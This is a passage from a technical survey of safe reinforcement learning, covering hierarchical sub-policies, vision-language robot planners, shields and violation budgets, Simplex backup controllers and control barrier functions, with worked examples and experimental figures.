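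The shortest route went through the lava rooms and needed four sub-policies, so the loop trained only those at first. One of them had to cross the upper lava room with probability 0.97. Because actions sometimes slipped, it reached only 0.88 before its training budget ran out. The optimiser then switched to a detour without lava and set targets of 0.99 for the five sub-policies along it. Once they met these targets, the whole system's success rate rose above 0.95. The high-level model's predictions stayed close to the measured rates throughout training, which took about 25 minutes on a laptop.

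In a second version, the agent saw only a small image of its immediate surroundings. The sub-policy for the upper lava room now reached 0.94, and the model predicted 0.91 for the whole route. That was four points short, so the loop again switched to the detour.

Neary and colleagues also trained a single policy on the whole task. It needed about 30 million training steps, compared with fewer than 2 million for the hierarchy. In a third version, where the agent rolled a ball through a physics simulation, the single policy failed even after more than 13 million steps, while the hierarchy succeeded after 450,000. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because only the hierarchy received information about the doorways.

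The last experiment used four labyrinths built from the same six rooms. The loop trained three sub-policies for the first labyrinth, using 150,000 steps. For the second, it reused two of them and trained one more. By the fourth, every room on the route already had a trained sub-policy. Before the ball had moved in the new labyrinth, the high-level model correctly predicted that the plan would meet the 0.95 target. The rooms were exact copies, though, and each sub-policy's position input was measured from its own starting point. A room with a different layout would have needed new training or at least new measurements.

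The theorem is sound, but the success rates used in it are estimates. In the first labyrinth, each estimate came from 300 trial runs that began at randomly chosen entry states. These runs measure the average success rate, but the theorem requires the rate from the worst entry state, so one bad starting position could go unnoticed. The samples are also small for such high targets. A sub-policy that succeeds in 297 of 300 runs has an estimated rate of 0.99, but at the 95% confidence level its true rate could be as low as 0.974. If all five sub-policies on the detour had that lower rate, the route would succeed only 88% of the time.

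### When one sub-policy changes the odds for the next

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tried to bound the error in such estimates. Their agent also crosses a map of rooms, but adversaries move between the rooms too, so what the agent meets on entering a room depends on what happened before.

The method trains each sub-policy together with a small abstract model of its room. It then calculates a limit on the model's prediction error that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The planner uses the success rates from these abstract models. It must also record which door the agent entered by, because the safe way out can depend on it.

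Training the sub-policies separately causes what Delgrange and colleagues call an initial distribution shift. During training, the designer chooses how often the agent starts in each state, but in the assembled system the planner and the other sub-policies determine this. In the worst case, the error measured during training has no relation to the error in the assembled system. Delgrange and colleagues prove that a bound still holds if training covers the states in which the agent will enter each room.

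However, the formula for this bound includes the largest mismatch between how often an entry state occurs in training and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. With a mismatch of only 1% and 1,000 states, that factor is about 21,000. Even without this factor, the bounds were uninformative in the experiments. The measured errors of the four abstract models ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the formula divides these errors by 1 − γ, which was 0.01. The guarantee therefore allows predictions to be wrong by 48 or more, although the values lie between 0 and 1.

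The controller performed better than its guarantee. On a map of nine rooms, the hierarchy reached the target in 55% of runs with one life and 70% with three, while an ordinary deep reinforcement learner never learned to reach it. Without retraining, the same four sub-policies reached the target in about half the runs on a map of 25 rooms, but in only 2.7% on a map of 49.

Delgrange and colleagues' figures only weakly support their claim that the predictions were close to what they observed. On a measure that gives less credit for slower successes, the planner's model predicted 0.138 for the nine-room map with one life, and the measured value was 0.075. With three lives, it predicted 0.434, and the measured value was 0.010. Neary and colleagues' simpler method predicted much better, probably because nothing in their labyrinths moved from room to room.

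*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) replaces each option's single success rate with a record of when and where the option succeeds or fails. A planner can then link options using their likely end states, and discard an option that can't succeed from its starting state.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) estimates the probability that every step of an option will be safe and uses that estimate to adjust the planner's choices. This is useful because an option can pass through a dangerous state and still finish its subtask. Because the estimate comes from a learned model, the method makes harm less likely but doesn't set a firm limit on it.

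### Long tasks for real and simulated robots

Many robots now use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, as the planner. *LADDER* (2026) tests such hierarchies on 145 tasks that involve moving between one and ten objects, with 2,024 simulated runs for each system. The longer tasks mostly extend shorter ones in the same scene, so that "put the carrot on the plate" becomes "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate".

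The table shows how often a learned policy completed the whole task alone and with a planner that gave it one subgoal at a time and checked the result through a camera. The last column shows how often the policy would complete the task with the planner if every subgoal succeeded as often as a single one does.

| Subgoals | Policy alone | With planner and checks | Expected from single-subgoal rate |
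|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 58.4% | 64% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 8.3% | 33% |

The planner helped a great deal, but by five subgoals the success rate was only a quarter of what we would expect from multiplying the success rates for single subgoals. Those rates evidently don't hold in the middle of a long task, where earlier moves have changed the scene. The longer tasks also involve more objects and more complicated instructions. Planning was not the main problem, because the same learned policy finished only 11.1% of the five-subgoal tasks even when the simulator supplied the correct subgoals and reported exactly when each was complete.

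Knowing when a subtask is complete turned out to be difficult, although Neary and colleagues had assumed it was possible. The learned policies in *LADDER* run continuously and do not detect that they have finished. Planners that moved on without checking left between 32.6% and 43.4% of subgoals incomplete and never returned to them. Camera checks reduced this to 3.4%. In a separate test, the model that did the checking recognised 96.6% of unfinished subgoals but only 59.4% of finished ones, so it was more likely to retry a finished subgoal than to move on from an unfinished one.

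Software agents can make the same mistake. In the AssetOpsBench tests, the coordinator carried on with data for the wrong machine.

The best system in *LADDER* completed 62.0% of all tasks. It used GPT-6 Astra to choose one tool call at a time, but the tools were programmed movements, and in simulation they received exact depth measurements. The best hierarchies with a learned policy underneath completed about 25% without help from the simulator. On two real robots, success on tasks with several subgoals was 1.2% and 5.6% without a planner. Adding one raised it to between 31.0% and 58.3%.

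In other systems, the upper level is the weak one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines a planner that proposes subgoals in the internal representation of a learned world model. When researchers replaced these subgoals with states from successful recordings, the lower level completed 73.3% of the tasks, suggesting that the planner's subgoals were the main fault. Similarly, a single-level planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) failed every pick-and-place task alone but became competent when researchers gave it an image of the right grasp as an intermediate goal.

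Developers need to test each level separately. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a planner trained on top of a faulty sub-policy may learn odd workarounds that hide the fault. Separate tests are not enough, because two well-trained levels can fail together. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes planners that produce sensible subgoals the controller cannot carry out, and controllers poorly suited to the subgoals their planner tends to produce. It proposes running the two together and continuing to train both on the results.

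### Misread and ignored goals

A sub-policy can also misinterpret the planner's commands. In a test described in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), a planner gave a robot the command "grasp the screw", but the sub-policy did not recognise the screw and picked up another object. The planner could command it to drop the object, but repeating the original command led to the same error. The paper proposes training the sub-policy on several kinds of command, so that when one fails the planner can use another, such as an instruction to move up and to the left.

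A lower level that ignores the planner's goals is harder to notice, because the robot may still do well. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, built a hierarchy in which a planner set waypoints for a robot arm and a learned controller moved the arm between them. They then erased the target position from every waypoint but left the images and instructions unchanged. On a set of long simulated tasks, the success rate stayed at 91.0%. The controller was relying on the images and instructions, and the planned positions had almost no effect.

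This matters for safety if people or software inspect the plan to decide whether the robot may proceed. They could approve a harmless plan that has little connection to what the robot is about to do. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, call this mismatch reasoning-action misalignment and note that it makes failures harder to predict and the robot harder to oversee.

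The first fix that Xie and colleagues tried made the controller depend so heavily on the waypoints that it largely stopped using the images to correct its movements, and success fell to 15%. A more limited version of the fix raised success to 96.2%. Erasing the planned positions now lowered success by 7.4 points, so the plan had some influence, but the controller still completed nearly 89% of the tasks without those positions. Xie and colleagues built the original hierarchy for this experiment and trained each version only once, so other robots may depend on their plans more or less than this one did.

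### Mismatched timing

Large models plan slowly relative to how fast a robot has to move. When Xie and colleagues tested a planner on a real two-armed robot, it took 1,094 milliseconds to produce a plan, and the robot moved for about half a second before it needed another, so the arms were moving only 29% of the time. Generating each waypoint in one step, instead of one number at a time, cut planning to 125 milliseconds and raised the share to 66%. Success hardly changed (48 of 60 trials before, 46 after), probably because the objects stayed still while the robot waited.

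Waiting for a slow model is a bigger problem when the surroundings change. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes HiRT, a system in which a slow vision-language model updates its guidance occasionally while a fast policy acts on the latest image. HiRT succeeded on 75% of tasks with moving objects, compared with 48% for a slower design. The two performed about equally well when nothing moved.

The fast policy may then follow outdated guidance. If a person reaches into the workspace after the planner has chosen a path, a controller that checks only its own movements may continue along that path. Sinha and colleagues warn that mismatches in timing or representation can cause unsafe behaviour that neither level would produce alone. They do not report how often this happens, and the robot experiments above measured completed tasks, not accidents.

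A planner can also propose a subgoal the robot can't safely carry out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking every subgoal from a language model against fixed physical limits before the robot acts on it. In a hierarchy of software agents, the planner can give each sub-agent less authority than its own, which limits the damage from a bad subgoal even when no check catches it.

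## Shields: blocking actions that lead to unsafe states

A shield blocks any action that could make a safety violation unavoidable, such as driving a car past the last point where it can brake before a cliff. A program computes the shield from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment, and the learned policy can choose any action the shield allows.

Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for conventional control software. Alshiekh and colleagues then adapted them to reinforcement learning, where an agent tries out actions before it knows what they do.

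### From a specification to a game

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to keep heating costs low. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Computing the shield takes five steps:

1. Turn the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that follows the trace and enters an error state as soon as the trace breaks a rule. For the tank, it has to remember how recently the valve moved.
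2. Write the abstraction as a second automaton. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and out at 0 to 1. The abstraction leaves out heating costs, which the agent has to learn. It may allow behaviour that the real tank never shows, but it must include everything the real tank can do.
3. Combine the two, so that each state records both the progress of the rules and the condition of the tank. This gives 602 states.
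4. Treat the result as a game. The agent picks actions, an opponent picks any outcome that the abstraction allows, and the agent loses if the error state is ever reached.
5. Compute the safe set, which contains the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the opponent does.

The last step works by elimination. Let Next(s, a) be the set of states that could follow action a in state s. Then:

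W₀ = all states except the error state

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states s in Wᵢ for which some action a has Next(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ

Each round removes the states from which the opponent can force the agent out of the current set. There are finitely many states, so the removals eventually stop, and the remaining set W is the safe set. The shield allows action a in state s exactly when Next(s, a) ⊆ W.

The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at the highest rate would fill the tank before the agent could close the valve.

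### A vehicle near an edge

A smaller case can be worked by hand. A vehicle has d free cells between it and an edge, and its speed is v cells per step. At each step it changes its speed by at most one and then moves. If it brakes as hard as it can, it covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 cells before it stops, so it can still stop if

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

With four free cells and a speed of 2, the vehicle has three options:

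| Action | New speed | Free cells left | Cells needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 3 | 1 | 3 | Blocks |
| Hold speed | 2 | 2 | 1 | Allows |
| Brake | 1 | 3 | 0 | Allows |

If the vehicle accelerates, it will go over the edge one step later, because its lowest possible speed will then be 2 and it will have only one free cell.

The elimination procedure finds the same safe states without the formula. Its first round removes states such as d = 1, v = 3, from which even braking leads over the edge on the next step. The second removes d = 2, v = 3, because braking there leads to d = 0, v = 2, which the first round removed. If the top speed is 4, a third round removes d = 5, v = 4, and the states that remain are those that satisfy the formula.

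Now suppose a gust of wind can push a moving vehicle one extra cell on any step. Stopping from speed 2 can then take two cells. If the vehicle holds its speed at d = 4, a gust could leave it with one free cell, so the shield has to block holding speed as well and allow only braking. The shield does this no matter how rare gusts are, because the opponent in the game can pick any outcome the abstraction allows.

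### Before or after the choice

A shield can filter the list of actions before the policy chooses, or correct the policy's choice afterwards. Both kinds use the same safe set. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both also satisfy *minimum interference*, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, taking that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. Because this property is relative to the abstraction, a shield whose abstraction includes gusts that never occur will block harmless actions and still count as minimally interfering.

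For a learner, filtering is equivalent to working in an environment where the unsafe actions don't exist. Any algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best policy in an ordinary Markov decision process will therefore find the best policy that the shield allows. The learner generally has to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. Otherwise the available actions could change for reasons it can't detect, such as the valve having moved two seconds ago.

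A shield that replaces unsafe actions after the agent chooses them works even with a policy that was trained without one. If the shield is used during training, though, the designer has to decide what reward to record for the action it replaced. Recording a penalty teaches the agent to avoid that action but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid it. Recording the reward from the replacement gives the agent no reason to avoid the original action, so the final policy may keep proposing unsafe actions for the shield to replace. With either method, the shield has to stay in place after training. Learning still converges as long as the rule for choosing replacements doesn't change.

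The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. This lets the agent learn about several actions in one step.

### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task. The computation times they report are all about two seconds or less per shield.

In two small grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. One grid also had bombs, where the robot could stay for at most two steps in a row, and the other had a moving opponent. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the grid with the opponent, only one version found the best route. It submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected an action.

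A simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing into walls at the end of training, but with one it never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank task, shielded and unshielded learners both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

The fourth task was the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine collects divers. The shield made it surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing early without any divers. The agent's scores stayed about the same, and it never broke either rule.

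These results show that, under favourable conditions, shields can prevent violations without slowing learning. The grid-world abstractions were exact, and the *Seaquest* shield received the true oxygen level and depth from the simulator, while the agent had to learn from screen images. A shield on a real robot would have to rely on sensors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) addresses this problem with a shield that takes noisy sensor readings and adjusts the probabilities of the policy's actions instead of classing each action as safe or unsafe.

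### Allowing a small risk

In many environments, no policy is completely safe, or the only safe one is to stand still. Designers may then accept a small probability of violation. Suppose the vehicle at d = 4, v = 2 has a 10% chance of meeting a gust on each step it moves. If it holds its speed once and then brakes, it goes over the edge only if gusts strike on two steps in a row, a 1% chance. A shield with a 2% limit should therefore let the vehicle hold its speed for that step.

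In 2020, Nils Jansen and colleagues introduced a simple shield that blocks an action if it is too much riskier than the safest one available. But such a shield checks each step separately, and small risks accumulate. If each of 100 steps carries a 1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 63%.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield can make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged when the limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state is zero. They also prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both.

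The proof uses an agent that starts by moving at random to one of two rooms, with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and a bad action that always causes a violation, and the probability of a violation must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the bad action in only one room is therefore safe, while a policy that takes it in both always causes a violation. When the agent reaches the first room and proposes the bad action, the shield can't determine what the policy would have done in the second. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with a safe policy, but if it allows the action in both rooms, it lets the unsafe policy through.

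A safe shield therefore has to rule out some safe policies. Heck and colleagues build shields that start by allowing only the safest actions, then add actions the agent has tried, as long as the whole set stays within the limit. One version adds actions using recorded runs, and another adds them between episodes while the agent operates. Adding them during an episode would break the guarantee.

The table shows the results for a simulated delivery drone whose policy ignored safety, with a limit of 20%.

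| Shield | Probability of a crash | Proposed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Zero-risk shield | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| Step-by-step risk limit | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from recorded runs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The step-by-step shield blocked nothing here, while the two new shields stayed within the limit and allowed far more actions than the zero-risk shield. The new shields help less when behaviour is hard to predict. For a drone that chose its actions at random, they allowed about 72% of actions, no more than the zero-risk shield. All of these shields also require the environment's exact probabilities.

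### The violation budget

The impossibility proof depends on the shield having no information about what the policy would do in other states. A shield can avoid the problem if the agent has to provide this information in advance. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) introduces such a shield for environments with known probabilities. With each action, the agent outputs a limit on the risk it may take from each possible next state.

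Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to unknown probabilities and call the permitted risk a *violation budget*. The agent starts with a budget p, the highest acceptable probability of breaking the specification. Two rules govern how it divides its current budget y among the possible next states:

- The budget for each next state s′ must be at least β(s′), an upper bound on the risk that remains from s′ if the agent acts as safely as possible. A state that already violates the specification has β = 1.
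- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, must not exceed y.

In the two-room example, the agent has a budget of 50%. It can follow either safe policy, assigning 100% to one room and nothing to the other, but it can't follow the unsafe policy of assigning 100% to both.

The vehicle works in the same way. Suppose it has a budget of 2% and wants to hold its speed. If a gust then leaves it with one free cell, its remaining risk is 10%, so that outcome needs a budget of at least 10%. The average condition becomes:

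0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × x ≤ 2%

The budget x for the outcome without a gust can therefore be up to about 1.1%. Accelerating makes a fall certain and would need a budget of 100%, so the shield blocks it. With a budget of only 0.5%, the vehicle couldn't always hold its speed, but it could choose between holding and braking with equal probability, because the rule also averages over the agent's own random choices.

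The budget limits the probability of a violation, unlike an expected-cost constraint, which caps the average total of a cost such as money spent.

### Learning the probabilities from samples

The 2026 shield doesn't need exact probabilities. Before training the agent, the designer runs a simulator many times for every action in every state and computes a range for each transition probability. The ranges are wide enough that all of them contain the true values with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The shield then applies the second rule to the worst probabilities within these ranges:

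average over the agent's choices of [ max over plausible P of Σ P(s′) · budget(s′) ] ≤ y

If the data show only that gusts occur on 5% to 20% of steps, the worst-case risk of holding speed is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, which exceeds a 2% budget. If more samples narrow the range to between 8% and 12%, the worst case falls to 1.44% and the shield lets the vehicle hold its speed.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy that follows it keeps the probability of a violation at or below p. This holds mainly because the average budget can never rise above p, and reaching a violation uses a budget of 1. The shield also always leaves the agent at least one permitted choice. The proof assumes a finite safety abstraction and a starting state from which p is achievable. In the real environment, the guarantee could fail if the learned ranges are wrong, which could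 happen in up to 5% of cases.

The shield is also close to optimal. For any safe policy, there is a permitted one whose total reward is at most 2Bε lower, where B bounds the size of the total reward and

ε = e / (e + p − β(start))

Here e is the largest error in the computed values of β. If these values are exact, the shield causes no loss compared with the best policy that is safe for every probability in the ranges. But small errors matter if the starting state leaves little spare budget. For example, with e = 0.001 and a spare budget of 0.019, ε is 0.05 and the possible loss is a tenth of B.

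This result also assumes that the history visible to the shield determines the full history. The assumption holds in the Pac-Man test, where the shield ignores coins but the player's path determines which ones are left. It appears to fail in one of the media-streaming tests, where the shield ignores a buffer that empties at random. Soundness doesn't depend on this assumption.

Another theorem bounds the loss compared with the best safe policy in the real environment, and the loss shrinks as the learned probabilities become more accurate. One version of this bound depends on how long a run can last before its safety is settled. The general formula for that time gives about 100 billion steps for ten states and a smallest-probability term of 0.1. The theorem shows that more data will eventually remove the shield's excess caution, but it doesn't give a practical sample size.

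### How much data the robust shield needs

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man. The required probability of obeying the specification was 50% in four of the six tests, 95% in ordinary Pac-Man, and 99% in the grid-world version where a robot that touched a bomb had to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more step. They used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and set the overall confidence at 95%.

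The robust shields met the required probability of safety in every test for which they could be built. In the same tests, a shield built as if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities often earned high rewards, but it frequently fell below the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate. With more data, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield built from the exact probabilities.

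In the version of Pac-Man where actions sometimes slip, small samples gave such wide ranges for the transition probabilities that no robust shield could be built. For example, suppose a model has 10,000 uncertain transitions and splits a 5% chance of error equally among them. If 100 samples of an action never lead to a certain bad state, the upper limit on that transition's probability is still 12%. With 10,000 such samples, the limit falls to 0.13%.

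The Pac-Man abstraction has 4,624 states, so taking 20,000 samples in each requires more than 92 million simulated moves for every available action. The designer also needs a simulator that can start from any state, and the guarantee applies to the real world only if the simulator's probabilities are right.

The proof is a better reason to trust the shield than the experiments, which are weak evidence about rare violations. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and each configuration had three training runs. A policy that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes would complete 15 episodes without a violation 46% of the time, so one evaluation can't confirm a requirement of 99%.

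### Building the shield during training

Without a simulator that can start from any state, the agent has to gather the data as it learns. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their shield estimates these probabilities from the agent's experience and updates every 1,000 episodes.

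In this setting, a cautious shield can keep blocking actions it has little data on, because the agent never collects the data that would show they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent bypass the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random, so training has no firm safety guarantee.

Caution did not always make the final policy safer either. In an aircraft test, the agent found a mediocre route early, and the shield then kept it on that route because the alternatives were less familiar. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's threshold was 5%. The threshold covers only the risk from upcoming steps, not risks already taken, so an episode's total risk can exceed it.

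The shield also checks only a fixed number of steps ahead. In one test, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then followed the chosen road for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, none were. In a second test, involving a spacecraft-like agent near a gravity well, lengthening the lookahead from 6 steps to 100 cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 4.0% but reduced the average reward from 24.6 to 8.3.

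### Wrong abstractions

Every guarantee in this section depends on the abstraction. If the designer of the vehicle's shield leaves out gusts, the shield works as designed but allows the vehicle to hold its speed at d = 4, v = 2. One gust then leaves the vehicle with a single free cell at speed 2, and a second gust pushes it over the edge while it is braking.

Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into the game. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the agent wins automatically, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the abstraction. The shield can detect the mismatch when it happens, but then has no safe set to fall back on. The robust shield's learned ranges protect against errors from small samples, but not against a simulator that omits gusts or an environment that changes after the designer collects the data.

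### The growth of the state space

The number of combined states is roughly the number of abstraction states times the number of states in the specification's automaton. The medic rule needs an automaton with 22 states, which turns a grid of 225 cells into a model with 4,950 states. Each additional moving object multiplies the total again.

Designers can keep the model small by leaving out anything irrelevant to safety. Pac-Man has up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) arrangements of coins for every position of the player and ghost. Leaving out the coins reduces the model to 4,624 states. This works only when few details matter for safety. Engineers more often use backup controllers and safety filters for systems with continuous positions and speeds, which have no finite list of states.

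Another option is to analyse only the states that the agent could reach soon. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to a two-player version of the game *Snake*. While a snake moved along a corridor, the shield computed the risk of each turn at the next crossing. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Computing a complete shield in advance for a similar game had taken about six hours, with a lookahead of only ten steps.

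The time still grew exponentially with the lookahead, and the average passed ten seconds near 30 steps. The method also has no guaranteed maximum time, so it suits agents that can wait safely for an answer, such as a warehouse robot that can stop at a junction, but not an aircraft in flight.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the limited use of shields mainly to the lack of software connecting shield computation to standard training systems, and it introduces a Python library that connects them.

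### What a shielded agent doesn't learn

An agent trained with a shield may never learn to avoid crashes, because it never experiences one. Könighofer and colleagues trained *Snake* agents with and without a shield, then had each play 1,000 games under both conditions. They also tried shields that penalised the agent 100 points for every blocked action. The table shows games won by agents whose rewards encouraged risk-taking.

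| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, 1% risk threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, 50% risk threshold | 741 | 925 |

All four agents did about equally well when tested with a shield, and none of them lost because of a collision. Without a shield, the agent that had trained without one did best, while those that had trained with shields collided more often.

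Penalties helped, but the agent trained without a shield still had fewer collisions. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agent receives the penalty several moves before the collision would have happened, which makes it harder to learn the connection between the two. With a more cautious agent, penalties from the strict shield greatly reduced collisions, but not to the level of the agent trained without a shield.

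A good record under a shield is poor evidence that the policy itself is safe. If the shield crashes or someone switches it off to save computing time, the policy may do worse than one that never had a shield.

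## Backup controllers and safety filters for physical systems

Engineers use the laws of motion to work out when a vehicle can still stop or turn away. They can't find its safe states by elimination, as they do for a shield, because its position and speed vary continuously. A learned policy controls the vehicle until it is almost too late to stop or turn away, and then a simple backup controller takes over or a filter corrects the policy's command. This approach is called runtime assurance because the safety check happens while the system runs.

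### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to change control software safely while the system is running. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha named the general idea "using simplicity to control complexity".

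*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proved correct. The system runs the fast program in a protected space where it can reorder items but can't add, delete or change them. If the fast program runs late or its output is out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct whatever the fast program does.

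Control is harder than sorting because there may be no way to check whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to let the system execute any command, correct or not, that leaves it in a state from which the backup can recover. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

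Let R be the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. Engineers have to prove something different about each component:

- For the backup controller, they prove that R contains no unsafe state and that the backup, started anywhere in R, keeps the system in R.
- For the switching logic, they prove that it hands over whenever the learned controller's next action could take the system out of R.
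- For the learned controller, they prove nothing about its choices, only that its faults can't corrupt or delay the other two components.

A system that starts in R stays safe, because at each step either the learned controller's action keeps it in R or the backup acts instead and keeps it there.

R can be smaller than the safe set because it depends on one particular backup. A vehicle might be able to swerve around an obstacle, but if its backup only brakes, R excludes the states where only swerving would avoid a collision.

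Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller runs complex software, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

This division of labour suits neural networks. Commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one expected no more than once in a billion flight hours, and no practical number of test flights could show that a neural network meets that standard. With Simplex, the backup and the switch need the strongest evidence of safety. But Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, warn that runtime assurance still requires some confidence in the main controller.

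### When the backup has to brake

Suppose a vehicle is 40 m from a stationary obstacle. Its backup brakes at a = 5 m/s², and the brakes take τ = 0.2 s to respond. If the vehicle holds its speed v during that delay, it needs this distance to stop:

D(v) = vτ + v²/(2a)

| Speed | Travelled during delay | Travelled while braking | Total | Decision with a 40 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | 3.6 m | 32.4 m | 36 m | May continue |
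| 19 m/s | 3.8 m | 36.1 m | 39.9 m | Must brake now |
| 20 m/s | 4.0 m | 40.0 m | 44 m | Backup must already have taken over |

The switching logic has to check the state that the next action would lead to, because checking only the current state could start the backup one step too late. Suppose the logic checks every 0.1 s and the learned controller, starting at 18 m/s, commands an acceleration of 3 m/s². After one step, the vehicle would need 37.1 m to stop and have 38.2 m left, so the logic allows the action. After a second step, it would need 38.3 m and have only 36.3 m. The logic therefore rejects the second step and starts the backup, which stops the vehicle with about a metre to spare.

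### Regions and simulated escapes

Few systems have a stopping formula this simple. Hobbs and colleagues describe two general ways to decide whether a state is recoverable. The first is to compute the boundary of R in advance, which makes the check during operation fast. But this computation can become intractable for systems with many variables, and the methods that remain tractable often produce a region much smaller than the true one.

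The alternative is to simulate the backup during operation. Before allowing an action, the computer predicts the next state and simulates the backup from there. The simulated path must avoid every hazard and end in a state where the system can remain safe indefinitely, such as a car standing still in a safe place or an aeroplane circling at a safe height. Simulation copes better with changing surroundings, but predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach.

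Simulation also allows a system to use an unverified backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof about the backup with checks during operation. The backup proposes escape paths, and the system stores the most recent one that passed the check. If the next proposal fails, the system can follow the stored path. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. The checker and the model it uses for its predictions must be verified instead of the backup.

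### Control barrier functions

A backup controller that brakes at full strength is abrupt. A safety filter can instead adjust the learned controller's command, usually using a control barrier function.

Suppose the system's state x changes according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f describes how the state changes when u is zero and g describes the command's effect. Designers choose a smooth function h that is zero or positive on the states they want to stay in and negative elsewhere. This h is a control barrier function if, in every state with h(x) ≥ 0, at least one available command u satisfies:

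∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. On the right-hand side, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h is large and the condition lets it fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero, so the system can get close to the boundary but not cross it.

At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. Among the available commands that satisfy the condition, it chooses the one closest to the learned controller's command u_des:

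u_act = the u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖²

If the learned command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

For the braking vehicle, with the delay left out to simplify the algebra, h = d − v²/10, where d is the gap and u is the acceleration. The gap shrinks at rate v, so h changes at rate −v − vu/5. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes:

u ≤ 5h/v − 5

The table compares this filter with a Simplex switch when the gap is 40 m and the learned controller outputs an acceleration command of 2 m/s².

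| Speed | h | Acceleration after filter | Acceleration after switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 30 | +2.0 m/s² | +2.0 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 17.5 | +0.8 m/s² | +2.0 m/s² |
| 18 m/s | 7.6 | −2.9 m/s² | +2.0 m/s² |
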